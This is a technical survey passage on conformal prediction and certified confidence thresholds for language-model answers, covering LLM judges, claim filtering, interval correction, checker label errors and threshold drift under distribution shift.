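With a threshold of 0.90, the system answered 87.6% of TruthfulQA questions and got 10.3% of those answers wrong, averaged over eleven models. That threshold does not imply 90% accuracy, however. On 300 questions from Natural Questions, a set of factual questions with free-text answers, it gave an error rate of 33% at an answer rate of 83%, although this test covered only five of the models and used different scoring.

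Raising the threshold from 0.50 to 0.80 reduced the answer rate on TruthfulQA only from 94.5% to 93.7%, and the error rate among answers from 11.5% to 11.2%. The paper attributes this to the clustering of stated confidence, which effectively left operators with two settings to choose from.

The same data could have supported a certificate without new questions. A model with the average results would have answered about 716 of the 817 questions, 74 of them wrongly. The exact upper limit on its error rate would be 12.4% if the operator had fixed the threshold of 0.90 beforehand, or 13.3% if the operator had chosen it from the five thresholds tested. Either limit would support a 15% target for similar questions, but not a 10% target.

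Eight of the eleven models had observed error rates below 10%. GPT-OSS 120B had the lowest, at 8.7%, with an upper limit of about 10.6%. So even this model would have narrowly missed a 10% certificate, though it had four times as many marked questions as Qwen2.5-14B had in Shen's trial.

The accuracy figures behind these results need an independent check. Without self-questioning, eight of the models scored between 89.0% and 89.2%. These included Mistral 7B, GPT-5.5 and Claude 5 Sonnet, whose scores one would expect to differ far more. Shen measured 67.1% for Gemma 3 12B on questions from the same benchmark, compared with 89.2% here. Both studies reordered the answer options, so the position of the right answer doesn't explain the difference. Shen ran compressed versions of the models, which might explain part of it.

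### A thousand repetitions

Jung and colleagues used 1,000 random splits to test language models as judges, because a single trial can't show whether a rule works 90% or 95% of the time.

They also tried a third rule, alongside the two described earlier (the loosest threshold with observed disagreement below the target, and a threshold tested with the exact binomial limit). The third rule treats confidence as the probability of agreement, so for 90% agreement it accepts every judgement with a confidence of at least 0.90. The figures for the tested rule are for a cascade of Mistral 7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, in which each model passes on its low-confidence comparisons and the operator divides delta among the three models. The other figures are for GPT-4 alone.

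| Comparisons and target | Face value: judged / target met | Observed below target: judged / target met | Tested: judged / target met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, 90% | 89.6% / 42.0% | 57.7% / 47.5% | 55.7% / 90.8% |
| Chatbot replies, 85% | 95.2% / 0.1% | 60.9% / 54.4% | 63.2% / 91.0% |
| Auto-J, 80% | 72.0% / 2.4% | 42.9% / 56.5% | 42.6% / 90.2% |

(Auto-J is a collection of comparisons for testing judges. "Judged" is the answer rate, and "target met" is the share of the 1,000 splits that reached the target.)

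With delta at 0.1, a valid rule should succeed in at least about 90% of splits, and the tested rule did so on all three sets. The rule in the middle column succeeds about half the time because it lowers the threshold until observed disagreement is just under the target, so the true disagreement is about as likely to be above the target as below it.

The 42.0% for the face-value rule is hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper. In a separate measurement on summaries, GPT-4 agreed with people on at most 78.8% of comparisons. If it judges 89.6% of them, agreement among those can't exceed 78.8/89.6, or about 88%, even with a perfect ranking, so it should almost never reach 90%. Unless the comparisons in the trial were much easier, the near-zero results on the other two sets are a better guide to what happens when an operator takes confidence at face value.

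None of this validates *stated* confidence. The tested rule uses a score called Simulated Annotators. In the main set-up, the judge sees five sets of example judgements, each standing in for a different human annotator, and the score averages the probabilities it gives to its verdict. Jung and colleagues don't name the score behind the face-value rule. They did measure stated confidence separately on summaries:

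| Judge | AUROC, stated confidence | AUROC, Simulated Annotators | ECE, stated confidence | ECE, Simulated Annotators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.548 | 0.755 | 0.194 | 0.039 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.607 | 0.704 | 0.211 | 0.043 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.578 | 0.654 | 0.335 | 0.103 |

A fixed-sequence test would be just as valid with stated confidence, but with AUROCs this low the judges would probably have had to abstain much more often. These models date from 2023 and 2024, so the trial is better evidence about the test than about today's judges.

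Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, show that a threshold chosen by observed error can meet strict targets far less than half the time. They used scores that measure how uncertain or varied a model's possible answers are, and chose the loosest threshold that met the target on calibration data. For Ministral 8B on biomedical questions, the error rate on new questions stayed well above strict targets. Some wrong answers had almost no variation across samples, so no threshold could remove them without also removing most of the right ones. The same problem arises when a model states a confidence of 100 for many wrong answers.

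### Choosing among ten candidates

In *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) extended the trial from two candidates to as many as twenty. With ten candidates, a target of 81% agreement and a delta of 0.1, the single-threshold rule reached the target in only 48% to 79% of 1,000 splits, depending on the judge, the data and the score. The scores again came from Simulated Annotators.

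The remedy has two stages. A conformal step first finds a shortlist length that keeps the response people prefer in at least 90% of cases. The judge then picks one response from the shortlist, and the system accepts it only if it scores far enough above the runner-up. The operator sets the required lead with a fixed-sequence test at a 10% error target, so the overall target is 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%. This rule met the target in more than 90% of splits for every judge and data set. It also accepted more judgements than the single-threshold rule when both rules used the same score.

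Li and colleagues attribute the single threshold's failures to confidence no longer rising with agreement. With more candidates, the judge has to spread its probability more thinly, so a high score is a less reliable sign of a good choice. Their measurements support this, but it doesn't explain why the guarantee failed. Fixed-sequence testing stays valid even when confidence doesn't rise with agreement, and the only effect should be that it accepts fewer judgements.

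Sampling error in the test data explains part of the shortfall. The test and calibration sets were the same size, so even a valid rule that only just meets its guarantee would appear to succeed in only about 82% of splits. But in the worst case, agreement *averaged* 74%, seven percentage points below the target. The implementation of the single-threshold rule probably broke a condition of the theorem, for example by continuing after a failed test.

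The shortlist contains the preferred response in 90% of all cases, but it could do so less often in the accepted cases. The proof of the two-stage guarantee therefore assumes that a larger lead makes a miss less likely. Li and colleagues checked this assumption on their data, where it appeared to hold. The 81% guarantee depends on it, unlike the binomial certificate, which is distribution-free.

### Stated intervals

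For a numerical question, a model can state an interval instead of a single confidence. Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, asked eleven models for an estimate and a 95% interval on 400 questions, such as the share of Germans who are extremely conscientious. The true values came from personality surveys, health surveys and job-market data. The models included GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, which are much stronger than the models in Shen's trial.

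The 95% intervals contained the true value only 9% to 44% of the time, depending on the model and its reasoning setting. Larger models did better, with Claude Opus 4.5 reaching 42.6% and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 only 9.5%. More reasoning effort widened the intervals but didn't significantly improve how often they contained the true value.

Hobor and colleagues then corrected the intervals with split conformal prediction, separately for each combination of model, reasoning effort and data source. They used 30% of the answers for calibration and measured each miss in units of the model's own stated width:

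s = |true value − estimate| / (upper end − lower end).

The correction sorts these scores and takes the one at position ⌈(n + 1) × 0.95⌉, called q. The new interval extends q stated widths on each side of the estimate. Suppose a model estimates 40%, with an interval from 35% to 45%, and q is 3. The stated width is 10 points, so the corrected interval runs from 10% to 70%. The correction uses the stated interval only to measure relative uncertainty, not as a 95% interval.

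After the correction, most groups came close to 95% coverage, but the intervals became very wide. Hobor and colleagues report that q was typically between 2 and 5, and describe this as widening the intervals two to five times. By their formula, the intervals become four to ten times as wide, because they extend q stated widths on each side of the estimate.

The calibration samples were also very small. Each data source had 100 questions, so a group had at most 30 calibration answers. With 30, the formula gives position ⌈31 × 0.95⌉ = 30, the largest miss in the group, so one bad estimate can determine the width of every interval. With fewer than 19 answers, the formula gives a position beyond the end of the list, and the only interval with a 95% guarantee is infinitely wide. The paper's recommended minimum of 15 calibration answers per group is below this threshold of 19.

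The corrected intervals also stay centred on the model's estimate. On one US health survey, the models' median estimate was 18.0%, while the median true value was 40.3%. Conformal correction can make such intervals wide enough to include the true value, but it extends them just as far in the wrong direction. Adjusting the estimates first, using separate questions with known answers, might give narrower intervals with the same guarantee.

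## Trials on long answers and on outputs that need a judge

A short biography written by a language model may make ten claims, nine of them true. A system that can only accept or refuse the whole text must either refuse it or pass on the false claim. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, proposed deleting the doubtful claims instead, with a guarantee that at least a chosen share of the resulting answers, such as 90%, contain no false claims.

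### One number for each answer

A language model splits the text into claims, and each claim gets a score. A program then deletes every claim that scores at or below a cut-off, and the language model joins the rest into readable text.

Suppose a model makes four claims about Marie Curie and states a confidence for each:

| Claim | Stated confidence | True? |
|---|---|---|
| She won two Nobel Prizes | 100 | yes |
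| She was born in Warsaw | 95 | yes |
| She died in Paris | 85 | no |
| Her daughter Irène also won a Nobel Prize | 70 | yes |

The cut-off must be at least 85 to remove the false claim, and that also removes the true claim about her daughter. The answer's score for calibration is 85, the highest confidence among its false claims. An answer with no false claims scores 0.

The operator finds this number for each of 300 marked answers. For a risk target of 10%, the operator takes the 271st smallest, as in split conformal prediction. If that number is 90, the system keeps only claims with a stated confidence above 90. By the rank argument given earlier, a new answer's number will be 90 or lower with a probability of at least 90%, and in that case the filter deletes every false claim in the answer.

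Three hundred answers with ten claims each give a sample size of 300, not 3,000, because the guarantee is about whole answers and claims in the same answer tend to be right or wrong together. A 10% limit on false claims would be much weaker than a 10% limit on answers containing any false claim. If each of ten claims had an independent 10% chance of being false, 65% of answers would contain at least one false claim.

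An answer with no claims left counts as a success. If the filter empties 40% of answers and leaves a false claim in 10%, then one in six of the non-empty answers contains a false claim. With stated confidence, ties at the highest confidence can cause the filter to empty every answer. If 30 of the 300 calibration answers contain a false claim marked "100", the 271st number is 100, and the filter deletes everything the model writes.

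### How much text survives

Mohri and Hashimoto compared five ways of scoring claims. One used the model's own stated confidence, and another used frequency, the number of times a claim recurred in five further replies to the same question. Random scores and the order of the claims served as baselines, and scores based on the true labels showed the best possible result. The researchers marked 50 GPT-4 answers from each of three datasets by hand.

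Frequency gave the most promising results:

| Questions | Answers with nothing false, before | After | Claims deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | about 25% | about 80% | about half |
| Natural Questions | about 75% | about 90% | about a quarter |
| MATH (mathematics problems) | about 75% | about 90% | about 10% |

Stated confidence also gave a reasonable trade-off between correctness and deleted text. It contributed to the frequency results too, because Mohri and Hashimoto used it to break ties. But their prompt described a confidence of 0 as suitable for claims very obscure or hard for anyone to know. GPT-4 may therefore have rated how obscure a claim was instead of how likely it was to be false. Asking directly for a probability might have produced a different ranking.

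Each calibration used only 25 answers, half of a dataset. Over 1,000 random splits, the average result was close to the target, but the standard deviation was about nine percentage points. Some of that variation comes from the test halves, which were just as small. Even so, an operator who calibrates once on 25 answers and aims for 80% could easily end up nearer 70%.

Cherian and colleagues applied the same filter to medical answers from GPT-3.5-Turbo. With a 90% guarantee and frequency scores, the filter kept only 24% of the claims on average. Using a trained mixture of frequency, stated confidence, position in the text and token probability raised this to 39%. The improvement supports the mixture as a whole and doesn't show how well stated confidence would work alone.

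Letting the guaranteed probability vary by prompt kept more of the text. For a question about how often a person needs a shingles vaccine, a 90% guarantee removed almost the whole answer, while a 63% guarantee kept almost all of it. At 63%, however, the chance that the remaining medical advice contains a false claim can be as high as 37%, which many patients would find too high. When the aim was to keep at least 70% of claims, the guaranteed probabilities ranged from 50% to 85%.

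Biographies were harder to filter. With a single cut-off for everyone, the filter failed more often for people whose Wikipedia pages had few readers. The scores also separated true claims from false ones poorly, so Cherian and colleagues allowed up to three false claims per answer in their main biography experiments.

### Steps that depend on one another

A reader can check most claims in a biography separately, but deleting a true step from a mathematical argument can leave a later step without support. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (Rubin-Toles, Gambhir and colleagues, 2025) gives an example about points on a straight line. Step 1 finds the slope, −3/2. Step 2 writes the same slope as −9/(p − 2), and step 3 sets the two equal. The filter that treats claims separately deletes step 2 but keeps step 3. Step 3 is true, but the reader can't see where the −9/(p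 − 2) comes from.

Rubin-Toles and colleagues therefore require every remaining step to follow from the question, accepted background knowledge and the steps kept before it. GPT-4o first draws a graph of which steps rely on which. Each step also has a risk score, which is high if the step seldom recurs in five alternative solutions. The method then has three stages:

1. For a given cut-off, delete every step whose risk is above it, and then every step that relies on a deleted one.
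2. For each calibration answer, raise the cut-off until the remaining argument first contains an error or an unsupported step. The cut-off at that point is the answer's single number.
3. Use these numbers to choose a cut-off for new answers, by the same rank argument as before.

The guarantee holds even if GPT-4o draws a bad graph, as long as people judge the filtered arguments directly. A bad graph only leads to more deletions. But judging every possible filtered argument is slow. It takes less work to mark each step once, assuming the steps it relies on are true. These labels depend on the graph, so mistakes in the graph can invalidate the guarantee.

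On the MATH problems, calibration with the cheaper labels still met the targets when people judged the filtered arguments. The filter kept close to 80% of the steps at 90% correctness. The filter that treats claims separately missed its targets under the stricter definition. On a second set of reasoning problems, which had only the cheaper labels, the new method also missed some targets.

A correct argument may still be incomplete. With a 90% guarantee, only 64% of the error-free filtered solutions contained the correct final answer. Asking the model to fill in the missing steps reduced the error rate from 28% to about 11%, compared with about 17% when the model started from solutions filtered claim by claim. The guarantee doesn't cover the new steps.

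### Why a test at 10% guarantees only 17%

*IntroConformal* (Atabuzzaman, Alexander and Thomas, 2026) filters claims that models make about images. It controls the average share of false claims among those kept, counting a response with no claims left as zero. Like the error rate among answers given, this share doesn't always fall as the filter gets stricter, so the method uses a Hoeffding bound, with 400 calibration images and a failure probability of 0.1.

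For one threshold fixed in advance, the margin is √(ln(1/0.1) / 800), or 5.4 percentage points, so a threshold passes the test at 10% if the observed share of false claims is at most 4.6%. But the procedure tries every distinct score as a threshold and picks the loosest one that passes. With up to 50 claims per response, there may be 20,000 thresholds. A union bound over all of them raises the margin to √(ln(20,000/0.1) / 800), or 12.4 points. The guaranteed upper limit on the share of false claims at the chosen threshold is then 4.6% + 12.4% = 17.0%.

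With 400 images and this correction, a 10% guarantee was impossible, because the margin alone is more than 10 points. Choosing twenty thresholds beforehand would have given a guarantee of 12.8%. Fixed-sequence testing, starting from the strictest threshold, would have given a guarantee of 10%. The testing would have been unlikely to stop immediately, because very strict thresholds delete nearly everything and so have an observed risk near zero.

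The first proposed score compares the model's internal states in its middle and late layers, and had an AUROC of 0.49 to 0.58. The second is computed by asking the model whether the claim is true and comparing the probabilities of "Yes" and "No". Its AUROC was 0.68 to 0.82. Neither score is a stated confidence. With the second score, the observed risk on test images was between 0.3% and 7.5%, well below the guaranteed limit of 17%.

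Atabuzzaman and colleagues say the 17% guarantee means that at least 83% of the retained claims are true in expectation. This holds only if empty responses count as entirely true. In one comparison, where an external image-and-text model scored the claims, the observed risk was 10.2%, but 57 of 100 responses lost all their claims. In the other 43, the average share of retained claims that were false was about 24%.

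### The label that marks an answer wrong

All of these error rates depend on who decides whether a claim is false. Cherian and colleagues had GPT-3.5-Turbo check its own medical claims against a reference answer written by a person or another model. Atabuzzaman and colleagues took labels from GPT-5.4 for two of their three tasks. A person who reviewed 372 of the labeled claims disagreed with 14% of the labels, which is more than the 10% target.

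They also flipped 15% of the calibration labels at random to test the effect of mistakes. The share of empty responses rose from 25% to 77%, but the true risk fell below 0.1%. Most high-scoring claims are true, so random flips mislabel more true claims as false than false claims as true, and the procedure chooses a stricter threshold. Systematic mistakes can have the opposite effect. If a judge regularly accepts one kind of false claim, the threshold becomes too loose, as Atabuzzaman and colleagues acknowledge.

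Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Against Which Oracle?*, measured this problem in systems that turn questions into SQL database queries. They tested four open models on 508 questions. Each model wrote 50 queries per question, and the system grouped the queries that returned the same result. It answered with a query from the largest group and used that group's share of the 50 as its confidence. The operator's guarantee, set using conformal risk control, was a joint error of at most 10%. The researchers tested it on 200 random splits of the questions.

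They compared four ways of deciding whether a query was right:

- The benchmark comes with one database for each subject area. A query passes if it returns the same result there as the benchmark's reference query. Two queries with different meanings can match by coincidence.
- A stricter test suite requires the results to match on 24 to 59 additional databases per subject area.
- An AI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, examined the answers that the suite rejected and decided whether the query or the benchmark was at fault.
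- Two SQL experts judged whether each query answered the question. They didn't see the reference query or the automatic verdicts, and they covered one run from each of two models.

When the operator calibrated and tested on the benchmark's own databases, the guarantee seemed to hold, with a joint error of 9.5% to 10.0%. When the suite marked the same answers, the joint error was 13.0% to 20.0%. Including a harder test, with calibration and test questions from different databases, the increase ranged from 2.73 to 10.23 percentage points. The experts' labels gave yet another picture:

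| Who marked the test answers | XiYan-32B | Kwai-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark's own databases | 9.9% | 9.8% |
| Test suite | 13.0% | 20.3% |
| SQL experts | 20.0% | 17.2% |

The stricter suite therefore gave a lower figure than the experts did for one model and a higher figure for the other. According to the experts, 15% to 18% of the answers the suite accepted were wrong, but only about 37% of those it rejected were.

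Many of the suite's mistakes came from the benchmark. One question asks for the phone number of a student called Timmothy Ward. The reference query searches for the name in lower case, but the database stores it with capitals, so the reference finds nothing and a query that returns the right number counts as wrong. Liu and colleagues estimated from a separate expert audit that 17.5% of the questions had a defective reference query (interval 12.2% to 22.8%).

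An operator who rechecks only the rejected answers can lower the measured error rate but not raise it, because every accepted answer stays marked as right. In the AI audit, which worked this way, GPT-5.6 Sol classed 35% of the rejected answers as real errors. When Liu and colleagues counted only these as wrong, Kwai-32B's joint error fell to 4.8%, averaged over three runs. However, the experts found that about 15% of Kwai-32B's accepted answers were wrong.

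When the queries were regrouped by their results on the suite, calibrating on the suite's verdicts reduced the expert-judged joint error by only 1.4 to 4.6 percentage points. The error would still have been roughly 13% to 19%, above the 10% target. The share of questions the system answered also fell, by about 17 percentage points for Kwai-32B and five for XiYan-32B.

Changing the confidence score didn't solve the problem either. Liu and colleagues tried six scores, including two based on token probabilities, and the benchmark's own databases gave a lower figure than the suite for every one. They didn't test stated confidence, but it would probably have the same problem, because the labels are the cause.

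The choice of checker also affects how well a confidence score appears to rank correct answers above wrong ones. Grouping queries by their results on the suite seemed to raise AUROC by 8 to 9 points when the suite provided the labels. Under the experts' labels, the gain was 7.0 points for Kwai-32B but only 1.5 for XiYan-32B, and the smaller gain could be chance. Researchers who compare confidence scores should therefore use labels from a checker that had no part in producing those scores. The same probably applies when one model both states its confidence and grades the answers.

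These results come from one benchmark and four models built on the Qwen family, so the size of the error could be very different elsewhere. But they show that a certificate can meet its target on the labels used for calibration and still have twice the target error when experts judge the answers.

### Adding the checker's errors to the bound

If the checker can be wrong, a certificate for error among answers limits only the share of accepted answers that *the checker* marks wrong. Some wrong answers may also pass:

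true error ≤ error according to the checker + share of accepted answers that are wrong but pass.

Suppose the system accepts 1,000 answers with a certified error of 5%, so at most 50 fail the check. If another 40 (4%) pass but are wrong, the true error can be as high as 9% (90 answers). It will be lower if some of the answers that failed were right.

The 4% must be a share of the accepted answers. The true error rises much less if the checker passes 4% of the *wrong* answers it sees, because 50 failures then correspond to at most about 52 wrong answers, or 5.2%. It can rise more if the checker wrongly passes 4% of *all* the model's answers. If the system accepts half of the answers, including all of these mistakes, the mistakes make up 8% of the accepted answers, and the true error could reach 13%.

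An operator can measure this share by checking a random sample of newly accepted answers by hand. If 8 of 200 are wrong but passed the checker, the observed share is 4%, and the exact binomial upper limit is 7.7% with a failure probability of 0.025. If the 5% certificate also has a failure probability of 0.025, then with at least 95% probability both limits hold and the true error is at most their sum, 12.7%. A larger sample with the same observed share, 40 of 1,000, would lower that sum to 10.4%.

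The operator can also use the sample more directly, by counting every wrong answer in it, whatever the checker decided, and calculating one exact upper limit on the error rate. If 15 of the 200 answers are wrong, the true error rate is at most 11.3% with 95% confidence, provided the operator chose the threshold using other questions. The operator then uses the checker only to choose the threshold, and the guarantee comes from the answers marked by hand.

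In about 2% of cases, the two SQL experts who marked answers by hand disagreed about whether an answer was right. A certificate for 1% error would be hard to interpret for questions like these, because the experts disagree more often than the certificate allows errors.

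## Tests of a threshold carried to new conditions

A certificate applies to future questions only if they resemble the calibration questions and the system still works as it did during calibration. Three kinds of change can invalidate it, and each needs a different remedy.

The questions can change. For example, users of a legal assistant calibrated on contract law may start asking about tax. The model may be as accurate as before on any given question, but the questions are harder on average.

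The relation between confidence and correctness can also change, so that answers marked "90" are right 80% of the time instead of 94%. This happens when facts go out of date, and can happen within a conversation. *Geometric Parrots* (2026), which tests models on spatial and physical reasoning from images, found that three identical assertions can make a model abandon a correct answer with little change in its stated confidence. No model's average confidence changed by more than eight percentage points in any condition. Answers from other models can have a similar effect, and *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (2026) found that setting a separate threshold for each model doesn't fully correct the problem.

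Finally, a new model version, prompt or scale can change how the system produces its stated confidence, even if the questions stay the same.

### When only the number changes

Stated confidence is especially vulnerable to this last change because it is text, and anything that alters how the model writes can alter it. A provider can update a model without telling its customers, and an operator who sees only text can't inspect the model to find out.

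Take the example with 300 calibration questions and a certified threshold of 90. Suppose an update raises the model's stated confidence by five points on every answer (capped at 100) and changes nothing else. The threshold of 90 now accepts every answer that used to be at 85 or above, which is 250 answers instead of 200, with 22 wrong instead of 12. The upper limit on the error rate for that group was 12.3%, so the 10% certificate no longer holds. If the rise were ten points, the threshold would accept 280 answers, 29 of them wrong, for an error rate of 10.4%.

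The effect is abrupt because stated confidences cluster on a few values. If a model gives half of its answers a confidence of 95 and an update lowers those to 90, a system with a threshold of 95 will suddenly refuse half of the questions.

How much stated confidence moves depends on how much the prompt changes. *Calibration Is Not Enough* reports an average correlation of 0.986 between stated confidences before and after a change to the prompt that asks for the answer, and 0.913 after a change to the prompt that asks for the confidence. Models with 32 billion parameters or fewer were less stable. Ghosh and colleagues found a much lower correlation of 0.126 between numbers and labels, but they tested a larger change on different models.

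A threshold can fail even when the correlation is high. The five-point rise in the example would leave the correlation close to 1, because a shift that is the same for every answer doesn't affect correlation. The size of the shift matters more. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) rephrased the request for confidence as a question on a percentage scale. All five models remained overconfident, and four of them shifted by less than ten percentage points. This is a stable result for a study of overconfidence, but a shift of nearly ten points could easily void a certificate.

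Moving to another model can change how stated confidence responds to a conversation and whether a program can read it, as well as its level. *Not One Belief* (2026) compared stated confidence before and after follow-up messages. Confidence fell in Qwen2.5-7B but not in any other model family with usable numbers, and in Phi-4 it rose on all four main messages. With Qwen3, a program failed to read the confidence in 96% of the replies that had been cut off, because the model had put the number inside its reasoning.

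A model update can also make stated confidence more reliable. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compared generations of GPT, Claude and Gemini models used as judges. With the prompts it used, the judgements of post-2025 models agreed better with their stated confidence than those of earlier models. A threshold set on an older model still has no guarantee on the improved one, and using it may exclude answers that the new model gets right.

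The most direct test of a certified threshold under a new prompt used the entropy of the model's answer probabilities rather than stated confidence. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* set a threshold on this entropy using its default prompt, with a 10% error target. When a new prompt asked the model to reason step by step, the error rate among answers was 20.3%. Recalibrating the threshold on the new prompt lowered the error rate to 6.7%, but the system then answered only 36% of questions.

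Recalibration is the obvious remedy, and for this kind of change it takes little work. The operator already has 300 questions with known answers and can run them again after every update. A program can mark the multiple-choice answers, and a person needs to mark only the free-text answers that have changed. Comparing the old and new numbers on the same questions reveals most changes before any marking. Each new certificate has its own failure probability, so the operator should divide delta among the expected updates.

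An operator who switches between two prompts can calibrate a threshold for each and use the stricter one. This is safe for joint error, because joint error never increases as the threshold rises. For error among answers, the chosen threshold must pass the test under each prompt separately. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) examines more generally which conformal guarantees remain valid when the settings in use differ from those in calibration.

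### How much a known change can cost

If an operator knew how far the new conditions were from the old, part of the guarantee would survive. The usual measure is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. For a list of possible outcomes it is

TV = ½ Σ |new probability − old probability|.

The bound follows from the definition of TV. The probability that the prediction set misses the right answer rises by at most TV, so coverage of 90% falls to no less than 90% − TV. Joint error, the probability that the system accepts a wrong answer, also rises by at most TV. Both events depend only on stated confidence and correctness, so it is enough to measure TV between the old and new distributions of those pairs.

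The error rate among answers can rise by more than the total variation (TV) distance. In the worst case, the change in conditions turns accepted right answers into accepted wrong ones, and the error rate among answers rises by the TV distance divided by the answer rate. With a distance of 5 percentage points and an answer rate of 67%, it could rise from 6% to 13.5%. With an answer rate of 20%, the same distance could add 25 points.

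The bound is often very loose. The five-point rise in confidence puts the new pairs at least 31 percentage points from the old ones, which would allow a joint error of 35%, but the actual joint error rises from 4% to 7.3%. To estimate the distance, an operator needs marked answers from the new conditions, and could use those to certify a new threshold. Without marked answers, the operator can compare only the confidence numbers, which may look the same as before even when accuracy has fallen sharply.

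### Reweighting the calibration questions

If only the questions have changed, the operator can give more weight to calibration questions that have become more common. Each question's weight is its likelihood ratio, which is its probability in the new conditions divided by its probability in the old ones. *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* (2026) credits Tibshirani and colleagues (2019) with extending conformal prediction to the case where only the questions change.

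Suppose 240 of the 300 calibration questions were general and 60 were legal, but half of the questions in use are legal. A general question gets a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and a legal one 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. At the threshold of 90:

| Kind | Accepted | Wrong | Weight | Weighted accepted | Weighted wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 170 | 6 | 0.625 | 106.25 | 3.75 |
| Legal | 30 | 6 | 2.5 | 75 | 15 |
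| Total | 200 | 12 | | 181.25 | 18.75 |

The estimated error among answers rises from 6% to 18.75/181.25, or 10.3%, so the operator needs a stricter threshold. Unequal weights also make the calibration set less informative. By a standard rule of thumb, its 300 questions provide about as much information as 192 equally weighted ones.

The exact guarantee requires known ratios. In practice an operator usually has to estimate them, which adds error. If users start asking about a subject that the calibration set lacks, no weighting can correct for its absence.

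Reweighting also assumes that, on any given question, the system is as accurate as before and states the same confidence, so it can't correct for a change in how confidence relates to correctness. If the model is updated but the questions stay the same, every weight is 1 and the outdated threshold doesn't change.

### Adjusting the threshold as outcomes arrive

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, drop all assumptions about the data, but they require feedback. Their method changes the level of a prediction set after each outcome. The same idea works for a confidence threshold λ. Let e be 1 if the system has just given a wrong answer, and 0 if it gave a right one or abstained. After question t, the operator sets

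λₜ₊₁ = λₜ + γ(eₜ − α),

where γ is a small step size. With γ at 0.01 and a 10% target, a wrong answer raises the threshold by 0.009, and any other outcome lowers it by 0.001.

The long-run guarantee takes three steps:

1. Add up the updates for T questions. The intermediate thresholds cancel, which leaves λ_T₊₁ − λ₁ = γ(total errors − αT).
2. Divide by γT and rearrange: joint error = α + (λ_T₊₁ − λ₁)/(γT).
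3. The threshold can't rise much above 1. Once it is above 1, the system refuses everything, makes no errors, and the threshold falls again. It therefore never exceeds 1 + γ, and joint error is at most α + (1 + γ − λ₁)/(γT).

If the threshold starts at 0.90, joint error over the first 1,000 questions can't exceed 11.1%, even if an adversary picks the questions. Over the first 100 questions, the limit is 21%. For prediction sets, Gibbs and Candès show that the adjusted level stays between −γ and 1 + γ, which bounds how far long-run coverage can be above or below the target.

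The guarantee doesn't limit the chance that the next answer is wrong, or the error rate among the answers given. Suppose an update makes the model wrong on every question, with a stated confidence of 100 each time. Starting from a threshold of 0.90, the system gives twelve wrong answers in a row before the threshold passes 1. It then refuses eight questions, which brings the threshold back to 1, and gives another wrong answer. From then on, it repeatedly refuses nine questions and answers the tenth wrongly. Joint error settles at the 10% target, but every answer users receive is wrong.

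Kotte notes that when joint error settles at α, the error rate among answers is α divided by the answer rate. This rate is above the target whenever the system refuses any questions.

*Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) calls the online guarantee a weaker one, suited to unknown and possibly abrupt changes where the other extensions don't apply. Guarantees over short periods need further assumptions. According to *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022), the original short-term result required a known amount of shift, data from a hidden Markov model and a prediction model that is never refitted. The newer method needs none of these, but its bound applies to short-term coverage only if coverage changes smoothly with the level. Stated confidence fits this assumption poorly, because moving the threshold slightly past 95 can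 change whether half of all answers are accepted.

### Kotte's sixteen transfers

Kotte tested both a fixed threshold and online adjustment on new data, with a 10% target for error among answers. For name extraction, Kotte carried thresholds from news articles to social media posts and to Wikipedia. For question answering, Kotte carried them from trivia questions to questions typed into Google. Error in name extraction is 1 minus the F1 score, which reflects both missed and invented names.

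| Transfer | Models | Base error on new data | Fixed threshold met target | Online adjustment met target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News to social media | 6 | 40–53% | 1 | 1 |
| News to Wikipedia | 6 | 43–63% | 1 | 1 |
| Trivia to Google questions | 4 | 75–84% | 0 | 0 |

The fixed threshold missed the target in 14 of 16 transfers. Online adjustment also missed it in 14 transfers at each of seven step sizes from 0.001 to 0.1. The exceptions were systems that answered almost no questions.

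In Kotte's main experiments, no threshold qualified for a 10% certificate on name extraction or question answering. The thresholds carried to the new data therefore probably never had a valid certificate, so the 14 failures don't show that 14 certificates broke.

Kotte's printed online rule also has the wrong sign. The system answers when the score is at or above the threshold, but the rule lowers the threshold after an error, so the system answers more. The results look as if the code did the same. On social media posts, Qwen2.5-3B refused only 1% of cases and had an error rate of 53%. A rule with the correct sign would have raised the threshold after each error, and the model would soon have refused most cases. Qwen2.5-72B refused every case, but the correct rule would have lowered the threshold after each refusal until the model started answering again.

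A corrected rule would hold joint error near 10%, but it would probably still exceed the target for error among answers. The minimum share of refusals ranges from 33% to 82% across these transfers. Even at the low end, with a third of cases refused, a joint error of 10% means that 15% of answers are wrong.

Kotte reports better results for gradual change. When the calibration data came from the earlier part of a dataset and the test data from the later part, the fixed threshold missed the target in 15 of 25 cases and online adjustment missed it in one. When Kotte made the data harder by repeating high-error examples up to three times, the failure rate rose from 8% to 56% with a fixed threshold but stayed below 12% with online adjustment. Both results come from an "original run", apparently made before Kotte corrected how the procedure selects thresholds, so some of the fixed threshold's failures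 may have another cause. An adjustment rule with the wrong sign can also look safe because it refuses nearly everything once it is doing well, so answer rates are needed to show that the adjustment was useful.

### A monitor that waits for evidence

Kotte instead proposes a monitor that receives the outcome of every question, including those the system refused to answer. For each threshold, it keeps a running upper limit on the error rate of all answers above that threshold. The limit is *anytime-valid*, meaning it holds at all times simultaneously, so the operator can check it after each question without an extra correction. The system answers only at thresholds whose limit is below the target.

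Checking continuously makes the error limit somewhat less precise. For one threshold, with delta at 0.1 and 200 answers, the limit is 10.3 percentage points above the observed error, compared with 7.6 for a Hoeffding limit checked once.

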